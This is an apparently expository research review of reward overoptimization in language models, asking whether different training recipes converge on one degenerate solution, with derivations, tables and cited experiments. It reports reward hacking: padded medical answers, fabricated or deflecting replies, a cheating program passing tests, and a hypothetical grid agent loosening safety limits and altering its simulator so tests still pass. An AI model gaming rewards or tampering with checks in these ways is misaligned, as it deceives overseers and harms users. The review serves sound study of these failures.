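# Do Differently Trained Models Converge on the Same Degenerate Solution?

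## What it would mean for different training recipes to reach the same bad solution

A language model first learns to predict text. Later rounds of training adjust it so that its answers score higher on an automatic grader, which may be a model fitted to human preferences, a set of software tests, or a second language model using a checklist. No grader measures everything its designers care about, so optimizing hard enough for the score can keep raising it while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization and have seen it under many kinds of training, but it is less clear whether these are all the same failure.

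In a clear example from medicine, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on health questions. A grader model checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The model's score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by practicing clinicians and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both clinician criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text. Much of this is because the points add up, so a reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much as a correct decision about urgency and is far easier to produce.

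The checklist score here is the proxy reward, the number that training raises. The clinicians' criteria supply the gold reward, which an experimenter measures but does not train on. A gold reward is still a stand-in for quality (in this study, another language model applied the clinicians' criteria), and choosing a different one can change which model looks better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred a trained medical model to its untrained base on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the base on 78.4%.

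Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further and call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimizing it. Even if they are right, the score could fail in different ways for differently trained models.

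### Two claims that come apart

The convergence claim is that different training recipes reach the same degenerate solution under enough optimization pressure. A training recipe is the full set of choices that produce a model: data, reward, starting model, algorithm, regularization and random seed. A degenerate solution is a policy (a model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) that scores well on the proxy reward in some narrow way without doing the intended task. The threshold claim is that mitigations do not help past some level of optimization pressure.

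The convergence claim and the threshold claim can each be true without the other. If every recipe ended in the long, padded fever answer, the convergence claim would be true, but a single change to the checklist might still fix all of the models. If instead one recipe led to padding, another to invented facts and another to refusals, and no known countermeasure helped with any of them beyond a certain pressure, the threshold claim would be true and the convergence claim false.

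Regularization and any change to the reward are part of a training recipe, so a claim that all recipes converge, including those with mitigations, would entail the threshold claim. The two claims are independent only when the recipes being compared differ in other ways, such as the starting model, the data or the seed. Most experiments test convergence across recipes that differ in these other ways.

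### How far a model has moved, and where the optimum lies

To compare recipes one needs a scale for how hard each has pushed. The usual yardstick is distance from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which reward training starts. For a trained policy π and a prompt x, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over answers y drawn from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, in nats if computed with natural logarithms. For example, if the reference gives an answer one time in eight and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats. KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of the change, so two models that are each ten nats from the same starting model may be far from each other.

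The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. It draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 4.5 nats for n = 256. Many papers had treated this expression as the exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers with equal probability, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n then returns the worse answer with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat, but it can badly overstate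 the pressure for short answers or very predictable models.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can travel much further. Developers often hold it back with a penalty on divergence, choosing π to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. The optimum has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix a prompt, require the probabilities to sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and so

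π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Because of the factor π_ref(y), an answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, and two answers with equal reward keep their original probability ratio. The factor exp(r(y)/β) shifts probability toward answers with higher reward. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

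As β shrinks, the reward increasingly outweighs the starting model's preferences, and the optimum concentrates on whichever answer has the top score. For one fixed proxy with a single top-scoring answer, every starting model that gives this answer any probability therefore has the same limiting optimum. Ties, which are nearly universal under a pass/fail reward, weaken this conclusion because tied answers keep their original proportions relative to each other. Real networks may also be unable to represent the optimum. When they can't, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β drives training toward a policy that gives almost only one valid answer, even though the ideal solution would have kept the variety of the original model.

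Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible answers, in which the average true quality starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates the two rarest answers and gives its top score to the rarest, whose true value is 0.10. As β falls, quality under the tilted policy rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. Best-of-n against the same proxy peaks near 0.68 and then falls toward 0.10. A third method, which can shift probability only in one direction and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the bad answer. When Wahi moves the scoring error to the most common answer, the first two methods lose quality from the start and move toward that answer instead. So the bad answer a flexible optimizer ends up giving depends on which answers the proxy overrates, and two quite different optimizers can end up giving the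 same one.

### Four levels of sameness

"The same solution" can refer to the shape of the quality curve, to behavior, to internal representation or to weights. People cite results at one level as if they settled the question at another, but there are counterexamples at each level.

Having reward curves of the same shape is the weakest sense in which two models can reach the same solution. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) took two small starting models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and trained each against two reward models built from the same families. They trained the reward models on the same pool of preference data and matched their accuracy. In all four pairings the proxy reward rose while the gold reward leveled off, but the policies behaved very differently depending on the reward model. When asked about laws, novels and towns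 that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so in 17% and 30% of cases. They had learned to deflect, leaving 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered and typically explaining how to look up the answer.

Models can also behave alike but differ internally. An internal representation is the pattern of numbers a network computes from an input. If two models give exactly the same output probabilities, then under a mild condition their final-layer representations must match up to an invertible linear map. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that this match can fail when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They construct two models with differently arranged internal vectors, then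 lengthen the vectors attached to the outputs until both models put almost all their probability on the same answers. The KL divergence between the models' outputs goes to zero, but their internal arrangements get no closer. They found a similar mismatch in their image classifiers. In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained student models to copy a teacher's output probabilities. Students could match the teacher's predictions even when a simple linear classifier could no longer recover concepts from their representations that it could recover from the teacher's.

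The reverse mismatch, in which models encode the same information but answer differently, appears between language models and their post-trained versions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of six open models and their post-trained versions to test whether each model encoded the truth of simple statements, some of them negated. The probes recovered truth at or near ceiling accuracy in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but not that two models store it in the same way. Even models with more closely matched representations could still behave differently. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that similar representations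 yield similar performance provided the experimenter fits a readout to them, whereas a deployed model answers with the readout it already has.

Closeness in weights, the numbers that training adjusts, guarantees even less. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) compared versions of a model trained on different synthetic data. Two had comparatively similar weights, yet one of them had the most unusual late-layer activations of the whole set on identical inputs. Another sensible measure is whether a behavior persists along a path between two models' weights. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), independent training runs taught models the same behavior through weight changes that shared only about a sixth of their direction. The behavior stayed intact all along the straight line between the weights of two of the resulting models,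 a form of mode connectivity. But models in the same region of weights can still behave differently. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model keeps its basic abilities over a much wider range of weights than it keeps its safety training, so two of its descendants could share a region and differ in what they refuse.

Which level matters depends on the use. To forecast what users will run into, we need to know whether the models behave the same way. A detector that reads one model's activations will carry over to another model only if both represent the solution in the same way.

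### What a mitigation can do to the curve

When gold reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure grows, a mitigation can delay the peak, raise it, or remove the fall. This table shows invented values of gold reward at increasing distances from the reference policy.

| KL divergence (nats) | No mitigation | Peak delayed | Peak raised | Fall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
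| 5 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| 10 | 52 | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 60 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 60 |

The mitigation in the third and fourth columns still helps, even though quality eventually collapses. A developer who stops at the peak gets 70 instead of 60, or can apply twice as much pressure before quality starts to fall. Only a mitigation that does none of the three would support the threshold claim, because its column would have to match the untreated one from some pressure onward. Even then, the result would be evidence about that mitigation only.

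Anything that slows learning moves the peak to the right on a plot against training steps, so an apparent delay may come only from the choice of horizontal axis. In the medical experiment, a KL penalty restored the clinicians' score only at a strength where the model had almost stopped learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also tracks the reward that training optimizes, to check that a mitigation has not merely slowed training.

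Real curves rarely fit neatly into one column. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a purpose-trained judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, compared with 542 for a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge. The first policy's gold rating then fell to 502 by step 460, while its judge's rating kept rising. The trained judge seems to have raised the peak without preventing the fall. But the off-the-shelf run was well behind at step 450 and ahead at step 460, so single readings from these runs deserve little weight.

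### What would count as an attractor

The convergence claim often comes with a stronger one, that the bad solution is an attractor: training reaches it from many starting points and returns to it after something has moved the model away. Both parts need testing. Training could reach the same solution from many starting points simply because they were alike to begin with. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the two starting models for the policies that learned to fabricate already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before any reward training, so they had little further to go. Deflection is better evidence that training brings models to the same solution, since the starting models left only 10% and 21% of factual questions unanswered and both moved far from those rates under the Llama reward model, although two starting models are still very few.

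Testing whether a model returns to a solution after displacement means pushing it out, resuming training on the original signal and watching where it goes. Work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broad harmful behavior, comes close to this design. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally, using a KL penalty to preserve behavior in other domains. Training can therefore find the narrow solution. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by the same team, reports that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient, as one would expect of an attractor. The decisive test is what the narrow model does when the penalty is removed and training on the same data continues.

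## Proofs about strong optimization of a flawed reward

One version of the convergence claim has a proof, and it follows from the formula for the KL-regularized optimum. Once a developer has chosen the reward, the reference policy and β, exactly one policy attains the highest regularized score, so every algorithm that fully solves the problem ends at that policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, include a compact version of the argument. Let Z be the sum over all answers of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π*, averaging over answers drawn from any policy π and rearranging gives

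average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The left side is the quantity that training maximizes. On the right, β · log Z is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the left side.

The same identity gives the distance between an imperfect run and the shared optimum. If a policy's score is ε below the maximum, its KL divergence from π* is ε/β. A shortfall of 0.001 is a divergence of 0.001 nats when β is 1 and 1 nat when β is 0.001. Under strong optimization, where β is small, two runs can therefore have nearly identical scores and still behave differently. The proof also requires a positive β, a finite Z and a network that can represent π*.

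### Which changes to a recipe move the optimum

Because π* is unique, two different training recipes either have the same π* and differ only in how they search for it, or have different π*s.

| Change to the recipe | Does π* move? |
|---|---|
| Random seed, learning rate or batch size | No |
| Update algorithm, with the same reward and penalty | No |
| Initial weights, with the reference policy held fixed | No |
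| Stopping early | No, but training never gets there |
| Reference policy | Yes |
| Reward model, or the data behind it | Yes, unless all rewards for a prompt shift by the same amount |
| β | Yes, unless all answers tie |
| Type of divergence in the penalty | Usually |

Most differences between training recipes, such as a new base model or new preference data, change π*, so the uniqueness of π* is no reason to expect runs that differ in these ways to agree.

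Implementations of the same algorithm can have different optimization targets. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over answers from the policy in training. The forward KL averages over answers from the reference policy and has a different optimum, in which probability is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for some constant Λ above the highest reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that implementations of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may have estimated the forward KL by accident. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the divergence on purpose to keep a model's coverage of different solutions broad.

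In some recipes, the target changes during training. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes an early method in which the developer picks a KL budget and a controller changes β by at most 2% per update to meet it. For a given reward and reference policy, the optimal policy's divergence from the reference falls as β rises, so if the controller settles, different seeds should reach the same policy. Runs with different reward models can meet the same budget and still end at different policies.

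### Why the shared optimum is often narrow

A unique optimum could still be a good one with plenty of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that under common settings it concentrates on very few answers. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels Z and leaves

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

β is commonly set to 0.001. At that setting, if the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.01 higher, the optimal policy makes the higher-scoring answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.1 gives a factor of about 10^43. A learned reward model can easily score two answers 0.01 apart when a careful reader would rate them the same, and then noise in the proxy determines which answer the optimal policy favors.

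When the higher-scoring answer is also the rarer one, β determines which answer the optimum favors. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer earned a reward of 0.75 and an answer about 6.7 times rarer earned 1.0. The two are equally probable when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The optimum favors the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10. A developer who gradually lowers β may therefore see behavior switch from the common answer to the rare one over a small range of β.

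*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is correct in the narrow sense that π* gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. But an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice, so this guarantee does little to keep answers varied.

Equal rewards lead to a different problem, because tied answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model at any penalty strength β. A correct answer that began 1,000 times rarer than another correct answer stays 1,000 times rarer.

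GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model favored. The theory only partly explains this. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it should still include some 2s unless the base model almost never produced them. A run that ended with only 2s had moved away from the optimum. Although the runs had the same target, those that collapsed did not all settle on the same number.

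Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference policy finds most likely. Every answer y that scores at least τ then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability as the anchor. The change in reward can be tiny. If the anchor has probability 0.5 and another good answer has 0.005, the bonus at β = 0.001 is 0.001 × log 100, or about 0.005.

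In the number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, a forward-KL version of MARA scored slightly lower than a standard method on the training reward (15.33 against 15.56). It scored higher on a separate reward model (1.60 against 1.28), a difference of about two standard errors. The threshold claim fails in theory for this kind of collapse, because changing the reward restores variety at any positive β.

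MARA leaves the proxy's errors about which answers are good in place, and in one respect it makes them more dangerous. Suppose a cheating program and an honest one pass the same tests, but the reference policy writes the cheating one 1,000 times less often. Ordinary training to the optimum preserves that ratio, while MARA makes the two equally likely as soon as the cheating program appears in the sampled answers.

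### Collapse on the way to the optimum

A policy can also lose variety because of the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses among finished answers and follows the exact gradient of average reward, with no KL penalty. Let p_i be the probability of answer i and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. The score from which the policy computes p_i rises at the rate p_i · a_i, because the policy learns from each answer in proportion to how often it samples it. It follows that

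d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, a wrong answer has the remaining 0.4, and a correct answer earns 1. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Their scores rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

The theorem is weaker than the abstract, which describes the log ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward and presents collapse as inevitable even with entropy regularization. In the theorem, the rate also depends on the probabilities. As wrong answers disappear, the advantage of the correct ones shrinks toward zero and the drift slows. If every answer earns the same reward, the probabilities don't change. Adding a KL or entropy term to the objective creates an optimum that retains every answer. But when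 the penalty is very weak, this drift could explain why runs in the number task lost one of two equally good answers. Sampling noise can give either number an early lead, which then grows. Different starting models can also collapse to different answers.

Sinha and colleagues remove the effect by dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. The policy then settles at probabilities proportional to reward. They trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of solutions it could find. Their method raised the share from 16% with ordinary GRPO to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for logical expressions.

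### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The paper represents a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. The set of all vectors that policies can achieve is a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. A reward function is also a vector in this space, and a policy's expected reward is the dot product of the two vectors.

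If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy direction from inside the solid raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can then raise the proxy only by moving along that face. The direction on the face that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward.

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this works. Let x be an answer's accuracy and y its padding, both nonnegative, and suppose limited effort requires 2x + y ≤ 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y. A policy that starts near zero raises accuracy and padding together until it reaches x = 1, y = 1. It can then raise the proxy only by giving up one unit of accuracy for every two units of padding it adds, so it moves to x = 0, y = 3. This move raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

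With a proxy of x + wy, the padded corner is the optimum for every w above 0.5, so a proxy that weights padding at 0.6 and one that weights it at 5 lead to exactly the same policy. When w drops to 0.4, the optimum jumps to x = 1.5, y = 0, which is the best policy under the true reward. In this setting, quite different rewards can share one degenerate solution, as the convergence claim requires, but a small correction to the reward can remove that solution entirely, contrary to the threshold claim.

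Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the fall occurs in simulations of small grids, trees and random environments, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the frequency in language-model training. It does show that a flawed proxy can often be safe to maximize.

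They also derive a rule for when to stop training if the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, because after that at least one possible true reward within the angle is falling. In the padding example, θ is 45 degrees and the vector has length √2, so the cutoff is 1. The proxy rises by about 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and about 0.45 on the second, so training stops at the turn.

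In the experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could decrease. In the padding example, the policy stops at a true reward of 1 when 1.5 was possible. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates θ.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

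Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy in the region where the proxy is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this can work depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

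Suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy has a proxy score above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. Raising the combined probability of all answers scoring above one million to one in 100,000 adds at least about 10 to the average proxy score and increases the KL divergence by only about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t), the same change increases the KL divergence by about 10 nats, because answers with such high scores were much rarer to begin with.

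A heavy tail therefore allows an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy barely affects the average true value, so the resulting policy has an enormous proxy reward but is about as good on average as the untrained model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and no finite β rules it out.

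The uniqueness proof also fails under heavy tails, because Z becomes infinite and the regularized objective has no maximum. There is an endless family of policies with ever higher scores, each of which can exploit different extreme answers. These policies have the same average quality but can differ in their rare bad behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but do not claim that training would find them. They think ordinary training with a small β would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

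Overoptimization does not occur if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The term exp((V + X)/β) then factors into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the optimum favors high true value just as it would if the proxy had no error. As β shrinks, average true value rises without limit if V has no upper limit.

Independence between error and true value is a demanding condition, and it isn't enough for errors to average zero at every level of true value. For example, a proxy might score most answers without error but make random errors on mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder on the score cannot raise the average true value above 1.

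Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of their samples were consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using the best example 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. An incomplete search can't exclude rarer and more extreme errors, but these results suggest that overoptimization in such models is more likely to come from dependence between error and quality than from heavy tails.

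Bounded rewards, including pass/fail tests, have no heavy tail in the strict sense. Capping a reward therefore fixes this failure, though it can introduce another. For example, a trading program with capped rewards receives the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one.

### How much a proxy must convey

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. In their model, the agent chooses a policy π, and the environment produces an outcome o with probability ρ(o|π). An outcome can be as large as the whole future record of a company's software. The true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer cannot specify r* in full, so the agent maximizes a proxy r̂. The designer must choose r̂ before learning which environment the agent will face, but the agent knows the environment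 completely when it acts.

The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, and the proxy depends on r* only through that message, then k must be at least I(r*; r̂). The message includes any human ratings, written principles and hand-coded rules.

The analysis uses two baselines to distinguish catastrophe from mere disappointment. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward available to a policy chosen without any information about the environment or r*. A robot with random network weights is a typical example. It falls over and does little good or harm. The primordial value V̄ is the best an agent can achieve when it knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to r*. A very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange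 the world into something unrecognizable. The analysis is meant for settings where V̄ is close to zero, varies little and lies far below V₀. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward under the arbitrary goal.

A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), replaces both baselines. The upper baseline becomes the value if nobody deploys an agent, and the lower becomes that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Under this definition, a catastrophe undoes what earlier human effort has achieved, and a robot that breaks a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe.

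The main theorem of the first paper gives a minimum for the information in any proxy that keeps performance at or above V†:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · d(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here d(a, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. In each environment, there is a highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome. Averaging this probability over environments gives one number for each outcome, and p is the largest of these numbers. The theorem's two main conditions are that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that r* is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

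A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable after the designer has fixed the proxy. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must rank a good outcome highest in nearly all of them. Each group requires about d bits, and knowing about one group doesn't help with another.

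For instance, suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then d is about 4 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to extract from human ratings, but little compared with the text used to train a language model, some of which also reflects human preferences. The paper suggests that a coding agent would need far more, with terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to cover. For d to reach terabytes, good outcomes must be astronomically rare.

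The independence condition matters even more, because it rules out learning about one outcome from another. A second theorem relaxes it by allowing known groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and p then measures the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would remain tiny for a coding agent, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But their calculation assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems wrong for a broad group such as "the power grid ran normally all year". A capable agent could reach some member of that group in almost any environment, which would put p near 1 and eliminate the multiplier.

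If its optimization is limited, an agent can do better than V₀ even when the proxy contains very little information. The proof starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts probability toward those with higher expected proxy reward, in proportion to exp(λ · expected proxy reward), where λ measures optimization pressure and plays the role of 1/β. It shows that for any positive information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some positive λ give an expected true reward above V₀. The only further condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in actual value.

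Their proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. At λ = 0, the expected true reward rises with λ at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the uninformed policies. Since that rate is positive, a small amount of pressure must help. This result, called Goldilocks' law, does not provide a way to find the right λ, and the gain may be tiny when η is small. But it does mean that limiting optimization can preserve some value even with proxies that would be catastrophic if fully optimized.

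### The same outcome or only the same low value

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem concerns average value and doesn't imply that different proxies lead to the same outcome. Under its independence condition, different proxies should usually lead to different outcomes. A proxy with almost no information about r* ranks the attainable outcomes nearly at random. If two such proxies were built separately and applied to a million equally attainable outcomes, they would agree on the best one about one time in a million. Agents optimizing them would do about equally badly but reach unrelated outcomes.

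The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that manages an electricity grid. If the proxy counts outages and checks that the software passes simulated tests, the agent can loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A proxy that also penalized changes to the safety limits would rule out this strategy but might lead to another. The paper accepts that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but raises the concern that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

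Different proxies produce the same bad behavior only if they have something in common, such as errors learned from the same ratings or a constraint that makes one corner optimal for many rewards, as in the padding example. None of these proofs establishes how common such overlap is among real reward models.

The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. But developers revise rewards between training runs, and an agent could keep asking people about outcomes it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of continual learning. The theorem also does not cover objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a model deployed with fixed weights may not be maximizing its training reward at all.

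The number of bits the theorem requires also depends on the task. When a chatbot answers one known question, the outcome is the text of the answer, and the model can write any text. Attainability is then 1, and the requirement in the numerical example drops from 4 billion bits to 4. The multiplier is large again when a proxy has to cover many situations that the designer could not foresee and knowledge about one of them reveals little about the rest.

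## Experiments that track true quality as optimization increases

None of these proofs shows when a real reward model's scores stop tracking true quality. Finding that point requires quality ratings for many answers at many levels of optimization, which are too expensive to collect from human raters. Researchers therefore often use a synthetic gold reward. They treat a large reward model's scores as the truth and use them to label pairs of answers. They then train smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimize a policy against a proxy, and score the policy's answers with the large model.

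This makes the gold reward exact and easy to obtain, but the experiment cannot detect the large model's mistakes about what people want. The errors of two reward models may also be more alike than those of a reward model and a person, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

### Two fitted laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard version of this experiment. The gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy usually had 1.2 billion. The researchers optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n selection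 and by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and shift the gold reward so that the initial policy scores zero. The average gold reward then followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

with a and b fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the best-of-n law, a is the initial gain per unit of distance. In both laws, b sets how quickly further optimization erodes the gain.

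Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law must be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b. Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

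The next table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 for both methods, b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | −3.00 | 0.62 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 draws, and returns to the level of the initial policy at d = 4. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e, or about 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at d = e², or about 55 nats. The location of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to b because b appears inside an exponential. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

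The two coefficients only change the scale of the axes, so two runs of the same method have curves of the same shape whenever the law fits them both. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, every best-of-n curve is 2x − x² times its peak height, and every reinforcement learning curve is x(1 − log x) times its peak height.

### What moves the peak

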